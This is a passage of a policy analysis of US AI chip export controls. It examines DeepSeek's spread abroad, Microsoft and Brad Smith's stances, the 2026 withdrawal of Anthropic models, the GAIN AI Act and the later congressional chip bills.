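DeepSeek has spread widely outside the West. Microsoft estimates its market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. The Financial Times article also gives figures of 18% for Ethiopia and 17% for Zimbabwe. American services face restrictions in Belarus, Cuba and Russia, so DeepSeek's share there is good evidence for Smith's claim that people who can't get American AI turn to China. But American services are largely missing in those countries, which is a much more extreme situation than a limit on the number of chips in Poland.

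Africa is a better test. Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek use there is two to four times as high as in other regions, and gives two reasons. DeepSeek is free, while many Western services require a credit card or a paid upgrade, and Chinese companies, including Huawei, promote it through partnerships and telecoms services. Huawei's position in African telecoms may be helping a Chinese AI company find users, which is the kind of lasting advantage Smith worries about.

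The caps probably don't explain DeepSeek's success. Microsoft's figures cover the second half of 2025, after the Trump administration had dropped the rule. DeepSeek still gained users in Ethiopia, whose chips the rule would have capped, because it was free and well promoted. More American datacenters might eventually make American services cheaper in Africa, but the companies running them would still have to charge less or give something away.

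The data have weaknesses. Microsoft estimates use from activity it records on its own products, then adjusts for differences in devices, operating systems and internet access. This method probably misses many companies that run a downloaded model on their own servers. Bright Simons of IMANI, a think tank in Ghana, told the Financial Times that there was no "scientifically rigorous way" to determine whether DeepSeek was pulling ahead in Africa.

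Simons did agree that Africans need cheap open models. He named Meta's Llama, an American model, as well as the Chinese options, and said people were also using African models such as Masakhane and InkubaLM. An American company could therefore compete with DeepSeek by giving away a good model, without sending any chips to Africa. Altman told the Senate hearing that OpenAI planned to release a leading open model that summer.

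Smith took DeepSeek more seriously over time. According to Tiber Creek Group's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), he said at the hearing that the model was not shocking, although the company's small size and young staff were surprising. By January 2026 he thought China had more than one competitive open model. He also distinguished DeepSeek's app, which Microsoft bans its employees from using because of concerns about data security and Chinese propaganda, from the open model, which developers can study and modify to remove harmful behaviour. This distinction somewhat weakens his security argument, since a country can use a Chinese model without sending its data to China.

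Local chips also matter less for everyday use than Smith's argument suggests. In the UAE, which leads Microsoft's ranking, 59.4% of the working-age population already used AI in the first half of 2025, before Washington approved the September chips. By March 2026 the figure was 70.1%, with Singapore second at 63.4%, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The rule had put both countries in Tier Two. These figures count Chinese AI as well as American, but they show that a country can adopt AI quickly with a limited chip supply, presumably because people can use chatbots that run in datacenters abroad.

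### Reliable supply after June 2026

Smith told the Senate that countries would need confidence in "sustained and uninterrupted access" to American AI. In a written answer to Senator Maria Cantwell, he objected to certain quantitative limits "absent a universal license", which suggests he was less concerned about the limits for companies with approved status.

In June 2026, the US government gave foreign customers a stronger reason for doubt than the caps, which would have limited how many chips a country could add. It took away a service people were already using. Nolan (2026), in *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy*, reports that the Commerce Department used export-control law to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide because of a cybersecurity risk. Weeks later, officials pressed OpenAI to limit early access to its GPT-5.6 models to partners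 the government had vetted. By 9 July, Fable 5 was available again and OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 publicly.

Smith thought the government had been right to act. He told Nolan that it had information about an urgent risk, but "it only had one regulatory tool it could use: an export control tool." He said officials used it only after Anthropic refused a request to take Fable off the market. He wanted the government to have better tools and clear rules, because companies can't plan without them.

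Politicians abroad drew a different lesson. One in France compared the shutdown to a blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, and a British lawmaker said hospitals and researchers had lost crucial technology overnight. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called it a lesson about relying too much on a few providers. The episode added to calls for "sovereign AI", in which a country controls both its AI models and the infrastructure they run on.

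Smith replied that people had misread the order as an attempt to cut off foreigners, when the government wanted to stop everyone from using the model. Even if he is right about the motive, this would not reassure a British hospital that lost access. Clearer rules would help companies plan, but a government that can withdraw a dangerous model in an emergency can still interrupt the work of people who use it. Smith called for "technology assurance", covering access to both markets and supply, without explaining how it would work. Washington could, for instance, promise existing customers advance notice or continued access to an older model, though notice would be hard to give if the risk were urgent.

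DeepSeek has an advantage that Smith doesn't address in his argument, because neither Washington nor Beijing can easily withdraw a model that a hospital has already downloaded to its own servers. The hospital would still need chips, maintenance and eventually a newer model, but its current one would keep working.

A customer who leaves an American supplier also won't necessarily go to China. European governments could turn to Mistral, or run an American open model in datacenters they control. They would probably still use Nvidia chips in many of those datacenters, so Microsoft could lose a cloud customer while the United States kept the chip sale and China gained nothing.

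## Microsoft's positions on chip bills in Congress

The same year Smith campaigned against chip limits for friendly countries, Microsoft supported the GAIN AI Act, a bill to make it harder to sell chips to China. The bill would make chipmakers offer advanced AI chips to American buyers before selling them to countries under a US arms embargo. Nvidia, whose biggest customers include Microsoft, fought the bill.

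### What the GAIN AI Act would require

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* with four other senators on 6 November 2025. It covers datacenter chips that exceed any of several performance thresholds, including a memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip moves data to and from its memory) of 1,400 gigabytes per second. That threshold is low enough to include the H20, a chip with reduced computing power that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

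A seller would need a licence to send these chips to a company if that company or its ultimate parent is located or headquartered in a "country of concern". The countries of concern are those under a US embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran, plus Hong Kong and Macau. The seller would need this licence to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in Warsaw, but not to supply a Polish bank there.

To apply for the licence, the seller would have to do the following:

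1. Publish a notice that the chips are for sale, and give American buyers at least 15 business days to ask for some or all of them.
2. Give preference to any American buyer who asks and then takes "material steps" to complete the purchase within another 15 business days.
3. Certify that it has no backlog of American orders for these or comparable chips, and that it can't reasonably foresee the sale causing one, or cutting production capacity for American buyers, in the next 12 months.
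4. Certify that it isn't offering foreign buyers better prices or terms than American ones.

The Commerce Department would have to refuse the licence without the certification, and could still refuse it with one. An American buyer who asked for the chips and then did nothing could delay a sale for about six weeks.

The bill doesn't say which American buyer comes first, and it bars officials from choosing, so small businesses and startups might still have to wait behind Microsoft. When the Senate passed an earlier version, Warren said in *Statement by Senator Elizabeth Warren on Senate Passage* that they would no longer have to "wait in line behind China's tech giants".

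### The exemption for trusted companies

The bill would also let a "trusted United States person" send chips to any country that isn't a country of concern without the licences that the main chip controls require. The trusted company would have to keep ownership and control of the chips once they were running. This exemption would have spared Microsoft its wait for licences in the UAE in 2025, though G42 would still have needed licences for its own chips.

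The bill sets some standards for trusted companies, and Commerce would write the detailed ones. A company would need physical and cyber security measures against diversion, and annual audits or attestations. Owners based in countries of concern could hold no more than 10% of the company. The company would also have to show a preference for chips from factories that support the revival of American chipmaking, and it couldn't put a majority of its computing power outside the United States.

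That last condition is a numerical limit almost the same as the AI Diffusion Rule's 50% minimum at home. But the bill has no equivalent of the rule's 25% and 7% limits on computing power abroad. The rule would have limited a cloud provider with a million H100s to 70,000 in the UAE, while the bill would let it put up to 500,000 there if it had no chips in any other foreign country.

The remaining limit might still matter, because a company that spent only half of its datacenter budget in the United States, the low end of Smith's estimate, would have to build at home about as fast as it built abroad.

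The exemption was a late addition. The Congressional Record's *SA 3714* (2025), an amendment that Banks and Warren proposed on 2 September, has no exemption and requires licences for most of the world. It excuses some groups of countries, including Poland, India and Israel, but not Indonesia, which Smith had also called an American friend. It also treats a country as a country of concern if US intelligence believes it is hosting, or intends to host, a military or intelligence facility linked to an embargoed country. That might have included the UAE, because American officials had suspected China of building a military facility at a port there. The exemption appears in the House text of 29 October from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), and in the Senate bill a week later.

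### Who supported it and who didn't

The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Amazon was joining Microsoft in supporting the GAIN AI Act. Microsoft had endorsed the bill publicly, while Amazon's cloud unit had told Senate staff that it was in favour, according to Particle News' *Microsoft and Amazon line up behind GAIN AI Act*. Anthropic also supported the bill, and Meta and Google took no public position.

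It is harder to tell exactly what Microsoft endorsed or who spoke for it. Outlook Business' *Amazon Joins Microsoft to Push AI Bill* and The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions* both relay the Journal's report, and neither mentions Smith, names another Microsoft speaker, or quotes a statement. Smith runs Microsoft's legal and public policy work, so he presumably agreed with the endorsement, but it was the company's, and he doesn't seem to have argued for the bill himself.

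The White House opposed the GAIN AI Act. In September, President Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, urged Senate Republicans to drop it, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The administration worried that the act would undermine its plan to flood world markets with American technology and conflict with recent deals to sell chips to China. The Senate still passed the act on 9 October as part of its version of the NDAA, the annual defense policy bill, but the House version did not include it. In November, White House officials were still asking Congress to reject the act, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in the *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025).

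The White House and Nvidia won when Congress left the GAIN AI Act out of the final defense act in December 2025. The defense act did include the COINS Act, which set new limits on American investment in Chinese technology. Legisletter's *H.R. 5885*, last updated in April 2026, shows that the separate House bill had not moved since its sponsor introduced it in October 2025.

The Commerce Department's January 2026 rule on chips for China keeps part of the idea. It requires exporters to certify that there is enough supply in the United States and that the sales won't delay American orders. The rule has no exemption for trusted cloud providers.

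### The objections, and how well they hold up

The chip industry criticized the bill early. Neuffer (2025), who runs the Semiconductor Industry Association, wrote to congressional leaders on 5 September that no company could realistically make the certification. Many of his objections were good, and the November text addresses several of them.

| Neuffer's objection in September | The bill in November |
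|---|---|
| It covers chips for gaming consoles | It excludes chips not designed or marketed for datacenters |
| It extends restrictions to more than 140 new countries | It requires licences only for buyers tied to countries of concern |
| Any American could stall a sale indefinitely by showing interest | The buyer must take material steps within 15 business days |
| Normal production times could count as a backlog | Only documented orders that will miss standard delivery times count |
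| Sellers must publish confidential business information | Sellers need not disclose customers, prices, terms or delivery dates |

Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (December 2025) raises two objections that still apply to the rewritten bill. A Chinese customer who knows that an American buyer can take the chips at the last moment will offer less for them or negotiate with someone else. And a seller who honestly didn't foresee a backlog could look careless to regulators a year later, after one has occurred. The second objection seems stronger, because the bill's supporters would hardly mind lower prices in China, and chipmakers depend on outside factories whose problems they can't predict.

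Supporters and opponents also disagreed about whether American buyers were short of chips. In CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, the trade lawyer Thomas Howell called the bill a solution to "a problem that does not exist". He cited Nvidia's assurance that it never deprives American customers to serve the rest of the world, and a White House official who had seen no shortage. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and the think tank American Compass disputed this in a joint letter (ARI, 2025). They noted that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had told investors in August that "Everything's sold out." They also argued that if chips were plentiful, Nvidia could fill its American orders, certify that it had done so, and sell to China.

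Microsoft's own evidence complicates the supporters' case. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said on 29 October that the company had not really been short of chips in recent years. "We were short the space or the power," she said, in remarks that Brookings quotes. She and Huang could both be right if Microsoft was getting its chips while smaller buyers waited, but the bill would not move smaller buyers ahead of Microsoft.

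Nvidia has since reported that H200 sales to China made up less than 1% of its datacenter revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). So giving American buyers first refusal on those chips would not have shortened their wait by much.

Howell also wrote that the bill would "resurrect key features" of the AI Diffusion Rule. If he was right, Microsoft attacked a policy in February and supported its revival in November. But the comparison is weak, because the November bill adds a right of first refusal and drops the rule's country caps. Their common feature is the requirement that a favoured company keep half of its computing power in the United States.

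### Is this consistent with opposing the caps?

On paper, the November bill comes close to what Smith had asked for in February, with security standards but no caps for friendly countries. His proposal had left open how to keep those standards after abolishing the second tier. The bill solves this by attaching them to the company that owns the chips, so they would apply to a trusted cloud provider in both Poland and the UAE.

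The September version fits Smith's position much less well, since it would have created new licence requirements for countries he wanted to ease chip exports to. ARI told senators at the time that the bill placed no restrictions on exports to partners and allies, but that became true only later. The reports of Microsoft's support date from November, when the exemption was already in the text.

Smith's argument about dependence on American technology makes the position harder to defend, because Huang applies the same reasoning to China. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* recounts Huang's argument that blocking Nvidia there surrenders the market to Chinese chips. Sacks's test for any export control, which CSIS quotes, was whether it would help American technology "dominate the world", and that test fits Smith's reasoning too. To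 support sales to Abu Dhabi but not to Shenzhen, Smith needs to believe that American chips would strengthen Chinese AI companies more than they would make those companies dependent on American suppliers. That belief is reasonable, and David Feith told the Senate much the same, but it doesn't follow from Smith's argument about adoption.

Commercial interest explains Microsoft's support more easily. The bill would give Microsoft priority over Alibaba and Tencent for Nvidia's chips and exempt it from the licences that had delayed it in the UAE. Microsoft and Amazon also design some AI chips for their own datacenters, and the first-refusal process would not apply to chips that a company makes exclusively for internal use. Given what Hood said about supply, the licence exemption was probably worth more to Microsoft than priority for Nvidia's chips.

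These explanations are compatible. Microsoft may well believe that America should supply chips to its friends and not its rivals, but it lost very little by supporting this bill apart from Nvidia's goodwill. Its position on a bill that restricted its own business would be better evidence of its principles, and Congress has considered some bills of that kind.

### The 2026 bills

Three chip bills took the GAIN AI Act's place in 2026. The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a say in decisions to export AI chips to countries of concern and temporarily ban sales of the most advanced ones. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track the location of exported chips and make exporters report diversion or tampering. The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands to stop selling chipmaking machines to China, and would apply American controls to those allies' companies if the allies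 refused.

In July, senators agreed to put all three into a large amendment to the fiscal 2027 defense bill, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026). The amendment's version of the AI OVERWATCH Act shortened the ban on chips like Nvidia's Blackwell from two years to 18 months. The bills had bipartisan support, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved its version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0. But Democrats blocked debate on the defense bill because of the Iran war and its cost, and by September the bill was stalled until after the elections. *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026) reported in August that the White House and the technology industry opposed the three measures.

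The bills' chances improved in November as Congress turned against Nvidia. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke in favour of restricting chip shipments to China, according to EconoTimes' *Johnson Backs U.S. Curbs on Chip Sales to China Amid AI Rivalry*. By 24 November, Talking Points Memo was writing about a possible veto-proof majority for tighter controls, but none of the three bills had become law by the start of December.

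Microsoft does not appear to have taken a public position on any of these bills. Its lobbying disclosures don't show where it stands, because the federal forms require companies to list the issues and bills they lobby on but not which side they take. A company that lobbies on the Chip Security Act might want to pass it, defeat it or change one definition. *Brad Smith* (Stan, 2026) reports that Smith complained in July about regulation without clear rules, but that complaint isn't a position on a particular bill.

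Microsoft is a longtime member of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group of about 80 companies. In a letter of 8 September 2025, ITI (2025) opposed both the GAIN AI Act and the Chip Security Act. A year later, it led a group of industry associations that asked Congress to keep the Chip Security Act out of the defense bill and also criticised the MATCH Act.

ITI's reasons seem similar to Smith's. Flynn (2026), in *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*, told the Senate Banking Committee on ITI's behalf that compulsory tracking would make foreign customers think the US government controls American technology, and pointed to European fears of an American "kill switch". Microsoft also has a direct interest in the tracking rules because it exports chips to its own datacenters and would probably have to comply with them.

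But ITI's letters are a poor guide to what Microsoft thinks. ITI opposed the GAIN AI Act, which Microsoft endorsed, and ITI wrote in its 2025 letter that the letter reflects its members' collective opinions "and not the position of any one company". Microsoft may agree with ITI about tracking, or it may have decided that a public argument with Congress or Nvidia wasn't worth having.

The Remote Access Security Act is the bill that would affect Microsoft's business most directly. Export controls mostly cover shipping chips, not using them over the internet, so Chinese companies can rent chips abroad that they can't import. The act would let the government control remote access too, so a cloud provider might need a licence to serve some customers. The House passed it in January 2026, but it was not among the three measures senators put into the defense bill. Senator Tom Cotton was still warning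 in November that China was getting advanced chips through "both smuggling and remote access".

ITI called the Senate version of this bill, by Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden, an improvement, but asked for narrower rules aimed at key areas of concern, such as computing power and malicious cyber activity. Microsoft has no clear public position on this bill either. It would put most of the burden on cloud providers, whereas the chip bill Microsoft did endorse would put most of it on Nvidia.
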